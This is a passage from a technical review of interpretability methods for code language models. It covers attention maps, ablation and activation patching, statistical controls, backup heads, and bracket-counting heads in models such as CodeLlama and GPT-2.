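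Rong and colleagues reweighted the attention of about a quarter of the heads in each of several late layers to favour code that connects the program's input to its output. They did not ablate heads. On obfuscated versions of one set of programs, the reweighting raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 64.0% to 77.4%, slightly above its 76.5% on the original code. On obfuscated versions of another set, accuracy rose from 71.4% to 80.4%, compared with 83.1% on the original code. So where these heads attend affects the model's answer, at least when many of them change together.

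The reweighting did not help with every kind of obfuscation. When the researchers reversed a condition and swapped its two branches, accuracy was 71.1% without reweighting and 70.8% with it. This makes sense, because more attention to a condition doesn't help a model that processes it incorrectly. Reweighting might also fail to help a model that doesn't distinguish `<` from `<=`.

### Do the maps point at the flawed line?

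If a detector calls a function vulnerable for the right reason, a good map should highlight the flawed line. *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras et al., 2025) tested this with attention, AttnLRP and integrated gradients. Each map describes the whole model, so it could hide the contribution of a single head that located the flaw. The attention maps added up the scores of every head in a layer, and the other two methods traced relevance back to the input through all the heads.

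They added up the scores in each line and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1. With $r_l$ for the result and $g_l$ equal to 1 for flawed lines and 0 for others, the overlap is

$$\frac{\sum_l \min(r_l, g_l)}{\sum_l \max(r_l, g_l)}$$

A vulnerable function that the detector missed counted as zero. The table gives results for six of the detectors, all tested on BigVul. F1 measures how well each one detects vulnerable functions.

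| Training data | Detector | F1 | Attention, first layer | Attention, last layer | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.085 | 0.096 |
| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.109 | 0.105 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.131 | 0.138 |
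| PrimeVul | CodeT5 | 0.29 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.006 |

These scores are very low. A map that gave every line the maximum score of 1 would score the same as the fraction of lines that are flawed, which is 0.10 for a ten-line function with one flawed line. The scores for detectors trained on BigVul or Devign are also around 0.10. LineVul and CodeT5 had detection F1 scores above 0.90, yet their maps located the flaws no better than those of much weaker detectors.

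Pintore and colleagues conclude that the detectors rely on spurious patterns. In one function, the flaw was a call to `strcpy`, but a CodeBERT model trained on Devign gave more attention to other lines, including a call to `memcpy`. Among Devign's 10,018 vulnerable samples, `strcpy` appears in 36, while `memcpy` occurs 766 times. The model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities. Swapping the two calls and checking whether the prediction changes would test this directly.

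Bad data could also explain some of the low scores. Earlier audits found that many of BigVul's "vulnerable" functions contain no vulnerability, so the lines marked as flawed are often wrong. About 40% of the vulnerable functions were also too long for the models, so the software cut them off after 510 tokens, possibly before the flawed line.

A map that matches the flawed line poorly may still represent the model accurately, because when a detector relies on irrelevant code, an accurate map should highlight that code. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studied older detectors based on graph and recurrent networks, which have no attention heads of this kind. For one detector, an explanation method scored 74% to 92% on fidelity, a measure of how well it finds the features behind a prediction, but covered only 7% to 64% of the lines that trigger the flaw.

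### Does attention explain predictions?

Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that very different attention patterns can produce the same prediction, which is the best-known argument against using attention as an explanation. If a model would output "No" whether a head attended to `<` or to `return`, the head's attention to `<` seems a poor explanation of the output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied later that year that the model's own pattern could still have contributed to the prediction, even if another pattern would have produced the same one.

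Defenders also point out that attention is part of the computation. Steenhoek and colleagues call it a direct explanation for this reason, unlike gradient methods, which researchers apply afterwards. Rong and colleagues' reweighting experiment supports the claim that attention affects predictions, and Katzy and colleagues' classifier shows that attention patterns contain information about whether an answer is right.

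An attention weight measures how strongly a head attends to a token, but not what information the head takes from it. In later layers, that token's vector may also carry information from elsewhere in the function. Steenhoek and colleagues acknowledge that attention scores can show only a correlation with the prediction.

The critics have the stronger case about reading a single map. The best evidence for attention as an explanation comes from changing the attention weights or training a classifier on many heads, and neither justifies treating the darkest token in one head's map as the reason for a prediction. An attention map can still help show where a head gets its information.

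Attribution scores don't settle the matter either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method depends on assumptions, such as what the input is compared with, and that researchers should report these with the heatmap. For the worked example, the most important assumption to report is the comparison program, because a map relative to `i <= n` measures something different from a map relative to a program with no check.

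## Ranking the heads and testing the ranking by ablation

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, which gives 1,024 token maps per program, too many to read. A head grid narrows the search, but the heads with the highest numbers are only candidates. Finding out whether a prediction depends on a head requires ablation, which means replacing the head's output and measuring how the prediction changes.

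### From token scores to one number per head

A head's score on one program is the sum of its token scores. Ranking heads over many programs requires combining these sums, and the method used can affect which head ranks first. The table shows how much each of three invented heads adds to $D$, the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes", on equal numbers of safe and faulty programs.

| Head | Safe programs | Faulty programs | Signed average | Average absolute value | Safe minus faulty |
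|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0.9 or −0.9 at random | 0.9 or −0.9 at random | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Head A pushes towards the right answer every time, but its signed average is zero because its positive and negative effects cancel. Ranking by signed average puts head B first, although B just pushes towards the word "No". Ranking by absolute value puts head C first, although C's effect has nothing to do with the check. Only ranking by the difference in effect between safe and faulty programs puts A first.

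Positive and negative contributions can also cancel within one map. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) uses absolute values for this reason, following a 2019 study of head pruning by Michel, Levy and Neubig. Absolute values make sense for finding active heads, but the score no longer shows which answer a head supports.

Signs can also be unstable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes connections between components that scored positive on some examples of a task and negative on others. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by bootstrapping, which meant drawing many random resamples of the examples and keeping the connections whose sign stayed the same. This would remove head C, and also head A unless the score for faulty programs is reversed so that a positive number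 always means support for the right answer.

A sensible ranking can still fail an ablation test. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) ranked a classifier's heads by the direction in which they pushed the prediction, by the size of their contribution, and by a combination of the two, then removed the top six heads from each ranking. The six heads that pushed hardest on correctly classified negative examples should have mattered most for negatives. Without them, however, the classifier got 273 fewer positives right and 47 more negatives right.

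*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined cases where a model writes the wrong sign in mathematics. In Qwen-2.5-72B, head L77H44 had the largest logit contribution towards the wrong sign, at 0.36, but removing it corrected none of the mistakes. In Gemma, all the heads' contributions were close to zero, so the ranking was mostly noise.

### Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching

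Zero ablation measures a head's effect as the drop in $D$ from a normal run of the model on a program to a second run with that head's output set to zero at every position. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with the head's average output over a reference set of programs, and activation patching replaces it with the head's output on the other program of the matched pair.

Suppose a head adds 2.4 to $D$ when the check is `i < n` and 1.6 when it is `i <= n`. The reference set for mean ablation contains equal numbers of both, so the head's average is 2.0. Holding the later layers fixed, the three tests give these results on the safe program:

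| Test | The head now adds | Removed from $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | 2.4 |
| Mean ablation | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Activation patching | 1.6 | 0.8 |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between the first two by splitting a head's output on program $x$ into its average and its deviation from that average:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. In the example, $\mu$ contributes 2.0 and $\delta(x)$ contributes 0.4, so most of the 2.4 effect of zero ablation is unrelated to whether the check is correct. Mean ablation and patching both isolate the part that depends on the check's correctness. Patching gives 0.8, twice the effect of mean ablation, because it replaces the head's output with its output on the other program, while mean ablation moves it only halfway there. If $D$ is 3.0 for the safe program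 and 2.2 for the faulty one, as before, patching this head closes the whole gap.

Mean ablation depends on a good reference set. If 90% of the reference programs had correct checks, the average would be 2.32 and the effect would shrink to 0.08. If the set were general C code, where the head adds only 0.5, the effect would be 1.9, and most of that would again be unrelated to the operator.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three tests on one scale. With $a$ for a component's activation on this program, $a'$ for its activation on the paired one and $v$ for the replacement, the dose is

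$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint and −1 swaps in the paired value. They apply the formula to single numbers inside the model, but the example head's contributions can also be used as $a$ and $a'$. Zero ablation is then a dose of −5, far outside the matched pair's range of −1 to +1. For a head that adds 2.4 on one program and 2.2 on the other, it would be −23. Zero ablation overshoots more when the head's contributions to the two programs are closer together.

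The choice between zero and mean ablation sometimes matters little. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five most important heads for school mathematics problems from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by 40.6 points with zero ablation and by 36.3 with mean ablation. But solving word problems is a much broader ability than telling `<` from `<=`, so a head's average output may be of little use for word problems. *Thinking Sparks!*, by contrast, found that mean ablation often barely separated one group of heads from another. It used zero ablation instead and interpreted large effects only as evidence that the model needs the heads in some way.

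Patching works in both directions. One can put the `<=` output into the safe program to see whether the right answer becomes less likely, or put the `<` output into the faulty program to see whether "No" becomes more likely. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested both directions while models copied an IP address or domain name from a record. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the one selected head had no measurable effect on the right answer, but the model had been almost certain of that answer, so there was little room for a drop. Inserting the head's output into a prompt with a different question raised the answer's log-probability by 1.22, compared with 0.06 for a random head.

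### Removing the right numbers

Zeroing a head's output at the wrong point can invalidate the whole experiment without causing an error message. In each layer of GPT-2 small, 12 heads each produce 64 numbers, and the output matrix then mixes all 768 into a vector of the same length. Removing head 0 requires zeroing the first 64 numbers before this mixing. Zeroing the first 64 afterwards removes a little of every head instead.

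Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect on a task that involved completing a repeated sequence of four words. Across all 144 heads, the effects of the faulty and correct ablations had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists shared no heads. Huang's code now checks that each intervention zeroes only the requested head's numbers and that undoing it restores the original output exactly.

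### Following a head's effect through later heads

Ablating a head shows its total effect, including whatever later heads do with its output. Path patching isolates one route. To test whether an early head influences the verdict through a particular later head, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on both programs and save every head's output.
2. Run the `i < n` program again, giving the early head its output from the `i <= n` program and keeping all the other heads at their saved outputs. Record what the later head now receives as input.
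3. Run the `i < n` program once more with that recorded input to the later head, and let everything after it run normally. The change in $D$ is the effect of this route.

One can also replace only the input to the later head's queries, keys or values. This shows whether the early head changes where the later head attends or what information it takes from those positions.

A head's total effect can differ a lot from its effect through one route. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compared removing retrieval heads completely with removing their output only from the input of selected later heads. Backup heads contributed more to the answer after complete removal, but their contribution barely changed or fell slightly after the narrower cut, so the loss of direct input could not explain the backup response.

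*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses zero ablation to rank the 16 heads of a physics model, then path patching to trace the connections between them. A model with so few heads can be tested exhaustively. Patching each of 1,024 heads on 200 program pairs takes 204,800 runs, so researchers commonly screen the heads with attribution patching first.

If the gradient screen misses a head, that head never reaches the exact test. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two kinds of failure that cause such misses. A few components can account for most of the error. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of it on GPT-2. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) therefore screens all the heads, flags those with unreliable estimates, and adds a second-order correction only to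 those. One could also patch the flagged heads exactly.

### Random heads and unrelated tasks

Removing any part of a model may do some harm, so the effect of removing a chosen head needs a baseline. In the compressed-sensing experiments, removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered scores by an average of 2.7% on HumanEval and 1.2% on MBPP, two sets of Python programming problems. On the school mathematics problems, the loss was 6%, with a standard deviation almost as large.

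The random heads should come from the same layers as the chosen ones. Four of Huang's top five heads were in GPT-2's first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the network. Removing a top-five head lowered the right answer's log-probability by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for heads from anywhere in the model and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws matched the chosen heads in either comparison. *Thought Anchors* (2025) also drew its random heads from the same layers as its chosen heads, but did so because those were mostly in late layers.

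Some heads with a convincing attention pattern barely exceed this baseline. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) intervened on heads that attend from verbs to their subjects. These heads had a significantly larger effect than random heads on one measure, which was based on all possible next words, but only a marginally larger effect on the other.

A second baseline is an unrelated task. Kadir and colleagues define selectivity as a head's effect on the target task minus its average effect on $K$ other tasks:

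$$\text{Sel}(h) = \Delta_{\text{target}}(h) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \Delta_k(h)$$

They used three: a different question about the same record, a vocabulary question, and simple arithmetic. For the C function, one could ask for the return type, the name of the first parameter, and the sum of two numbers.

Removing one of Huang's heads lowered the log-probability of correct arithmetic answers by about 0.27, two-thirds of its effect on the word sequences. The difference between the two effects was not significant ($p = 0.078$), and it was smaller in a larger repetition ($p = 0.274$). So the heads matter for the sequence task, but there is no good evidence that they are specific to it.

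Li and Subramani (2026) ran a broader test, with six tasks and five models, in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* For each task, they selected a circuit (a set of components that supports a behaviour) from all the attention heads and feed-forward blocks. With one common attribution method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP scores, the gap was 5.4 points.

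Most of the shared components were feed-forward blocks, so the overlap between circuits is weaker evidence against specialised heads than it appears. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and only three of them were heads. One was an attention sink, and the other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task.

### Held-out programs and a thousand tests

The top head in a ranking is partly there by luck, so its effect should be measured again on programs that were not used to choose it. Huang used half the examples to choose heads and the other half to test them. The two halves ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.974, but all the examples followed the same simple template. Rankings on real code will probably be less stable. All variants of a function should also stay in the same half, because choosing a head using `i < n` and then testing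 it on the same function with `k < count` adds little evidence.

Testing more heads produces more false positives by chance. If none of 1,024 heads had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would still produce about 51 "significant" heads. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00005. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses weak effects.

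Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. One sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/1024$. Every head up to that point counts as a finding. On average, at most about 5% of these findings are false, or about three in a list of 60 heads. Ahmad and colleagues use this kind of correction for their components.

The number of random draws also limits how small a p-value can be. A thousand draws can't give one below about 0.001, and it takes at least 20,479 for any single head to be able to pass the Bonferroni threshold. Huang avoided this problem by testing the five chosen heads together in a single test.

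### Which programs and which measure

Many studies test only examples that the model originally got right. This is reasonable when the aim is to explain how the model succeeds, but accuracy then starts at 100% and can only fall. Suppose a head has nothing to do with bounds checks, and removing it reverses 5% of the verdicts at random. Accuracy on the programs the model got right drops to 95%, because every reversal is a new mistake. If the test set also included an equal number of programs the model got wrong, accuracy wouldn't change, because the reversals that corrected those verdicts would offset the new mistakes.

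Testing only correct cases also misses heads that normally cause mistakes. Katzy and colleagues could find a net gain from switching heads off only because half the completions in their sample were wrong. A good test set for the C example would include programs the model gets right and wrong, with results for safe and faulty programs reported separately.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure. GPT-2 got none of Huang's arithmetic right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy there. It got 99.5% of the word sequences right, but an ablation could make it much less confident on those without changing an answer. Huang ranked heads by the right answer's log-probability because it still changed in both cases. Log-probability has a ceiling too, as Kadir and colleagues' near-certain answers show, but the logit difference doesn't. *Thought Anchors*, which needed complete answers to mathematics problems,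 chose problems that the model solved 10% to 90% of the time.

### When removing a head changes nothing

If $D$ stays the same after an ablation, the head may be irrelevant, other components may have compensated for its loss (self-repair), or another head may already do the same job. Kadem and Zheng point out that such redundancy makes the result of a single removal ambiguous.

The best-studied case is GPT-2 small completing the John and Mary sentence. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name-copying heads. The logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the two separate removals combined.

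Gong and colleagues also kept the backup heads at their normal outputs while the main heads were missing. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had been supporting the answer. The same test can help explain a null result in a code model. If freezing the later heads makes $D$ fall, they had been compensating. If $D$ still doesn't move, the head may be irrelevant, have a duplicate, or work only through the heads that are now frozen.

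Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on. Suppose one head adds 2.0 to $D$ and a later component always subtracts a quarter of whatever that head adds, so together they contribute 1.5. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so $D$ falls by 1.5 instead of 2.0. The later component seems to have made up for 0.5 of the loss, even though it followed the same rule before and after the removal.

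They tested this in four models that judged statements true or false, by gradually changing the signal from one or two important neurons. Later components responded almost linearly, and lines fitted at three signal levels predicted the responses at levels in between fairly well. Of 81 later components, 52 opposed the signal, 16 reinforced it and 13 showed no reliable relationship. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

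I find this explanation more convincing than one based on dormant backup heads, at least for small changes, because a component that switched on at some threshold wouldn't produce a straight line. It explains less about redundancy, where two heads supply the same information and a later component needs only one of them. In either case, testing heads one at a time can make an important head look unimportant.

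### Removing heads in groups

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) gives an example of why groups matter. Early in the training of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, removing L3H1 and L3H2 together damaged the model's handling of ambiguous words much more than removing either one alone. But 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs, so testing every pair is rarely practical.

Kadir and colleagues' second search method is greedy. It removes the head with the largest effect, then repeatedly removes whichever remaining head does the most additional damage, up to ten heads in total. This can reveal a backup head once the main head is gone, but it can miss two perfect duplicates, because removing either one has no effect while the other is present. In their experiment, the search considered only the 30 heads with the largest individual effects.

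Another option is to remove random groups of heads. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) ranked 1,152 heads with 200 ablations, each removing about 5% of the heads, and used a regression to estimate each head's effect from the changes in accuracy. This takes much less compute than 1,152 separate ablations, but on average any given pair of heads is removed together in only 0.5 of the 200 ablations. The method therefore finds heads that matter when some other heads are missing, and will usually overlook heads that duplicate each other.

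Gong and colleagues' method starts from heads already known to matter. For every other head $u$, it measures how much the effect of removing $u$ grows once the set $S$ of main heads is gone:

$$\text{growth}(u) = E(u \mid S \text{ removed}) - E(u)$$

Here $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output probabilities. A backup head scores high, while a head that is always important scores about zero. In the name task, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score calculated on the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that scores of the latter kind sometimes cannot identify a backup, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activations, gradients and single-ablation effects.

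The method worked less well outside this familiar example. In 12 further tests, the scores agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A head that passes all these tests may still belong to just one of several sets of components that can produce the behaviour. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for such alternatives in GPT-2. They used training to find a small set of connections that could do a task with all others set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

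On the name task, the two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both gave the right answer every time, although they shared only 4.1% of their combined connections. On Python docstring completion, the two circuits were 98.9% and 100% accurate, with an overlap of 11%. Across 20 searches per task, less than 1% of the connections found appeared in all 20 circuits.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid mechanism among many. The evidence that this applies to individual heads is weaker than these percentages suggest. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads but more than 30,000 connections, so two circuits could use many of the same heads through different connections. A search that optimises thousands of connections may also produce a circuit that works on its own but that the full model doesn't rely on.

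One result also complicates their argument. They found a chain of three connections, running through L10H7, that gave 86.7% accuracy on its own. When they excluded all three from the search, it found a good circuit only after they split the task by the order of the names. In the full model, removing any one of the three connections left accuracy at 99.8% or above, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. It's not clear why, since removing one connection should already break the chain.

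Other studies support the milder claim that the method influences which components a researcher finds. The heads found by Kadir and colleagues' two searches overlapped by only 12% to 20%, but removing either set did about equal damage. Li and Subramani found that circuits produced by two attribution methods for the same task overlapped by 23%, while circuits produced by one of those methods for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

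Even after a successful ablation, "L12H3 is the head responsible for bounds checks" is therefore too strong a claim. It would be safer to write that patching L12H3 lowered $D$ by 0.8 on held-out pairs, more than patching other heads in layer 12 did, and had little effect on unrelated questions. Calling it "the" head would also require evidence that no other set of heads can perform the same function, which a single ranking can't provide.

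## Deciding what a head does: brackets, variable scope and behaviour on other text

Researchers often name a head after the task on which they found it, so a head whose removal hurts bracket completion becomes a "bracket head". *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) criticises this habit, partly because one head can do different things on different inputs. Ablation can show that a head matters, but not what it does. If removing a head makes a model worse at judging bounds checks, the head might compare operators, keep track of which variable is which, or just help the model answer yes-or-no questions. Kadem and Zheng cite a head in a four-layer model that serves several functions depending on the context. Removing such a head disrupts all of them at once.

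Some heads matter for almost every task. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* calls these universal heads, and Kadir and colleagues filter them out by subtracting each head's effect on unrelated tasks. But when the skill being tested is as broad as code generation, a head that passes this filter could be doing any of many narrower jobs.

### Testing a proposed job

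Suppose someone claims that a head raises the logit of `))` when a line of code needs two closing brackets. Recall is how often the head raises that logit when the line needs `))`, and precision is how often the line needs `))` when the head raises the logit.

Suppose 100 lines need `))` and another 100 don't. If the head raises `))` on 90 of the lines that need it and 60 of those that don't, its recall is 90% and its precision is 90 out of 150, or 60%. Ordinary code is less balanced. If only one line in ten needed `))`, then among 1,000 lines the same head would raise it correctly on 90 and wrongly on 540, and its precision would be 14%.

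A head can do well on both measures for one set of programs and badly for another. It therefore helps to test whether the head's behaviour transfers to programs with different names, structures or languages, and to look at what it does on text unrelated to the task.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for heads that carry what the model is about to do next, selecting them by whether their outputs transferred between programming languages. For example, they copied head outputs from a prompt asking for a palindrome check in C++ into one asking for a check for repeated letters in Python, and trained a mask to select the heads that made the model start a palindrome check in Python. A head that only carries C++ tokens would not have this effect. The search selected 122 heads. Adding their combined output from a Python program to a C++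 one also triggered the right operation up to 96% of the time, although the language model that judged the results gave credit for partial implementations.

These heads also show that a successful transfer is weak evidence that the heads involved are necessary. When the researchers stopped all the other heads in layer 20 and above from reading the description of the next step, the model could still usually carry out that step. But performance also stayed largely intact when they restricted the 122 heads to attending to the first token and left the others alone, so other heads can do the same job. Performance fell sharply only when they restricted a larger set of 250 heads in this way.

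### Two bracket heads with the same attention pattern

Closing brackets is a good task for studying heads because the right answer is always clear. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (Miller, Rai and Yao, 2025) used CodeLlama-7b, an open code model with 32 layers of 32 heads. The model's tokeniser has separate tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so the model normally closes a line like `print(str(str(12` with the single token `)))`. Each of the study's 168 prompts was a short comment describing the line, followed by the unfinished line.

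They made a head grid for each number of brackets, using every head's logit contribution to the right token minus its contribution to a rival with one bracket fewer. A few heads stood out, and two of them behaved very differently:

| Brackets needed | Rival token | L30H0 | L27H24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | `)` | Helps | Helps |
| Three | `))` | Helps | Hurts |
| Four | `)))` | Helps | Hurts |

L30H0 promotes the number of brackets that the line needs, while L27H24 promotes `))` regardless of how many it needs. In a grid made only from two-bracket prompts, both would have looked like bracket-counting heads.

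The choice of rival partly explains this. When the line needs three brackets, the rival is `))`, so a head that always promotes `))` must get a negative score. When it needs four, the negative score means that L27H24 raises `)))` more than `))))`, perhaps because the vectors for `))` and `)))` are similar.

Both heads attend mainly to the name of the innermost function whose bracket is still open, so their attention maps don't distinguish them. Miller and colleagues conclude that L27H24 tracks the context correctly but associates it with the wrong answer. The heads must differ mostly in what their $W_V$ and $W_O$ matrices take from that token and write. The number of open brackets can't be determined from the word `str` alone, so L30H0 probably relies on information that earlier layers have stored at that word's position. The study didn't ablate either head.

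### Scoring every head in seven models

Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, extended this to seven models and scored every head. They used one template for each number of brackets from one to four. The two-bracket template is

```python
#print the string 691
print(str(691
```

and the others differ only in the number of `str(` calls. The number is a random integer between 100 and 999. Each template supplied 350 prompts for scoring heads, 150 for choosing settings and 150 for the final test.

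For each prompt, they multiplied the head's output by the unembedding matrix and compared the logits of the four bracket tokens. The head was correct if the right token had the highest logit. A head counted as accurate on a template if it was correct at least 70% of the time.

| Model | Heads | Accurate on exactly 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 templates | Model's accuracy, three brackets | Model's accuracy, four brackets |
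|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 144 | 11 / 1 / 0 / 0 | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 384 | 10 / 2 / 0 / 0 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 720 | 18 / 4 / 0 / 0 | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 38 / 3 / 1 / 0 | 0% | 0% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 1,024 | 27 / 6 / 0 / 1 | 98% | 87% |
| Llama2-7b | 1,024 | 18 / 2 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 1% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 1,024 | 23 / 4 / 0 / 0 | 100% | 83% |

L30H0 in CodeLlama was the only head that was accurate on all four templates. It was right almost 100% of the time, compared with an average of 96% for the full model.

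Accuracy on a single template is weak evidence that a head counts brackets, because a head that always ranks `)` first is right on every one-bracket prompt and wrong on all the others, whatever the code. Most of CodeLlama's 27 single-template heads are accurate on one bracket, including L0H0, in the model's first layer. L0H0 seems more likely to favour `)` in general than to count brackets. The six heads with high accuracy on two templates are more interesting, because a fixed preference can't produce that result.

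A model also doesn't seem to need a general bracket counter. Pythia-6.9b completed 83% of the four-bracket prompts correctly even though none of its heads was accurate on more than two templates.

To measure recall and precision, Rai and colleagues needed a definition of promotion that doesn't depend on the other bracket tokens. They counted a head as promoting a token if the token's logit was at least half the highest logit the head gave to any token in the vocabulary. They then tested each token on a set of prompts, half of which needed it. Most heads had low recall and low precision. A few had high recall, but almost none had high precision.

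A head can be accurate but imprecise. Suppose a head gives `)`, `))`, `)))` and `))))` logits of 3, 5, 4 and 2 on a two-bracket prompt, and 5 is its highest logit for any token. It ranks the correct token, `))`, first, but by this definition it also promotes `)` and `)))`. A head that promoted all four tokens on every prompt would have 100% recall but 50% precision, because half the prompts in each set need the token.

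Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion and argue that predictions come from the sum of many unselective components. But the low precision is partly due to the strict definition. Softmax probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so a head that raises the logit of `))` by 5 and that of `)))` by 4 still makes `))` more likely relative to `)))`. A head with low precision can therefore still be useful, although its low precision is a good reason not to say that it fires only for two brackets.

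Feed-forward neurons are more limited than attention heads because each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and the input determines only the size and sign of that multiple. One CodeLlama neuron promotes `)` with a negative multiple and `)))` with a positive one, but it can't promote `)))` without also promoting `))))`. Heads can write different vectors on different inputs, which may be why only a head was accurate on all four templates.

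### Amplifying the reliable heads

Rai and colleagues argue that a model with heads that give the right answer can still make mistakes because its unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. In GPT-2 XL, for example, head L30H16 was at least 70% accurate on three-bracket prompts, while the full model got none of them right.

Their steering method, RASteer, tests this by amplifying the reliable heads. It ranks heads by the number of templates on which they are accurate, breaks ties using a combination of recall and precision, and multiplies the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Amplifying ten heads raised GPT-2 XL from 0% to about 100% on three and four brackets. With 60 heads, every model reached about 100% on all templates, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets.

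The amplification did little harm to general coding. With 20 heads amplified, CodeLlama's score on HumanEval fell from 30.48% to 29.87%, Pythia's rose from 10.36% to 10.97%, and Llama2's rose from 11.58% to 17.07%. HumanEval has 164 problems, so CodeLlama solved one fewer, Pythia one more and Llama2 nine more.

Rai and colleagues also ranked heads by activation patching. Amplifying those heads worked about as well as amplifying the RASteer heads in the larger models, but badly in most of the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying the ten best RASteer heads gave about 100% accuracy on four brackets. Adding five heads that patching had found at earlier positions in the prompt reduced accuracy to 4%. These five heads pass information to later heads, which may not work properly when the signal is stronger than usual. A head can be important for a task without being useful to amplify.

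In Pythia, amplifying either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%. Amplifying a head shows that its output can produce the right answer, but not that the model normally depends on it.

### What the bracket templates leave untested

Within each template, only the number changes. Each extra bracket also adds a `str(` call, so the answer can be predicted from the length of the prompt. A head that responded to the number of `str` tokens, or to the distance from the start of the line, would do as well as one that matches brackets. The test prompts come from the same templates, so they can't be used to tell these heads apart.

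A harder set would include `print(str("(" + "7"`, which contains three opening brackets but needs only two closing ones because one is inside a string. It would also include other functions, square brackets and other languages such as C, where a condition like `if (i < n` needs one closing bracket. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic data may exaggerate how well the method works.

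The earlier study used more varied prompts, with `list` and `set` as well as `str`, between 2 and 12 opening brackets, and sometimes some brackets already closed. CodeLlama failed on 20 of the 84 prompts that needed three brackets, and all 20 failures had nine to eleven opening brackets. These failures would be the most informative cases to examine, but the paper averages L30H0's contribution over each group of prompts, so it's unclear whether the head was still right when the model failed.

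### Heads that connect variables to types and definitions

Brackets are pure syntax, but reading a program also requires connecting a variable with its type, its definition and its scope (the part of the program where its name is valid). North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo's *Beyond Syntax* looks for heads that move type information to variable names in Llama 2 7B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B. The abstract also mentions function scope, but the experiments cover only variable types, and the paper leaves scope to future work.

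A head qualified if its attention from the variable's name was strongest to the type in every example of generated Python, Java and Go code. All three models had such heads. Requiring all three languages is a useful control because a head that always attends to the previous token could pass on Java alone, where the type comes just before the name (`int x`). Go puts the type after the name (`var x int`), and a decoder can't attend to later tokens, so there the head presumably attends from a later use of `x`.

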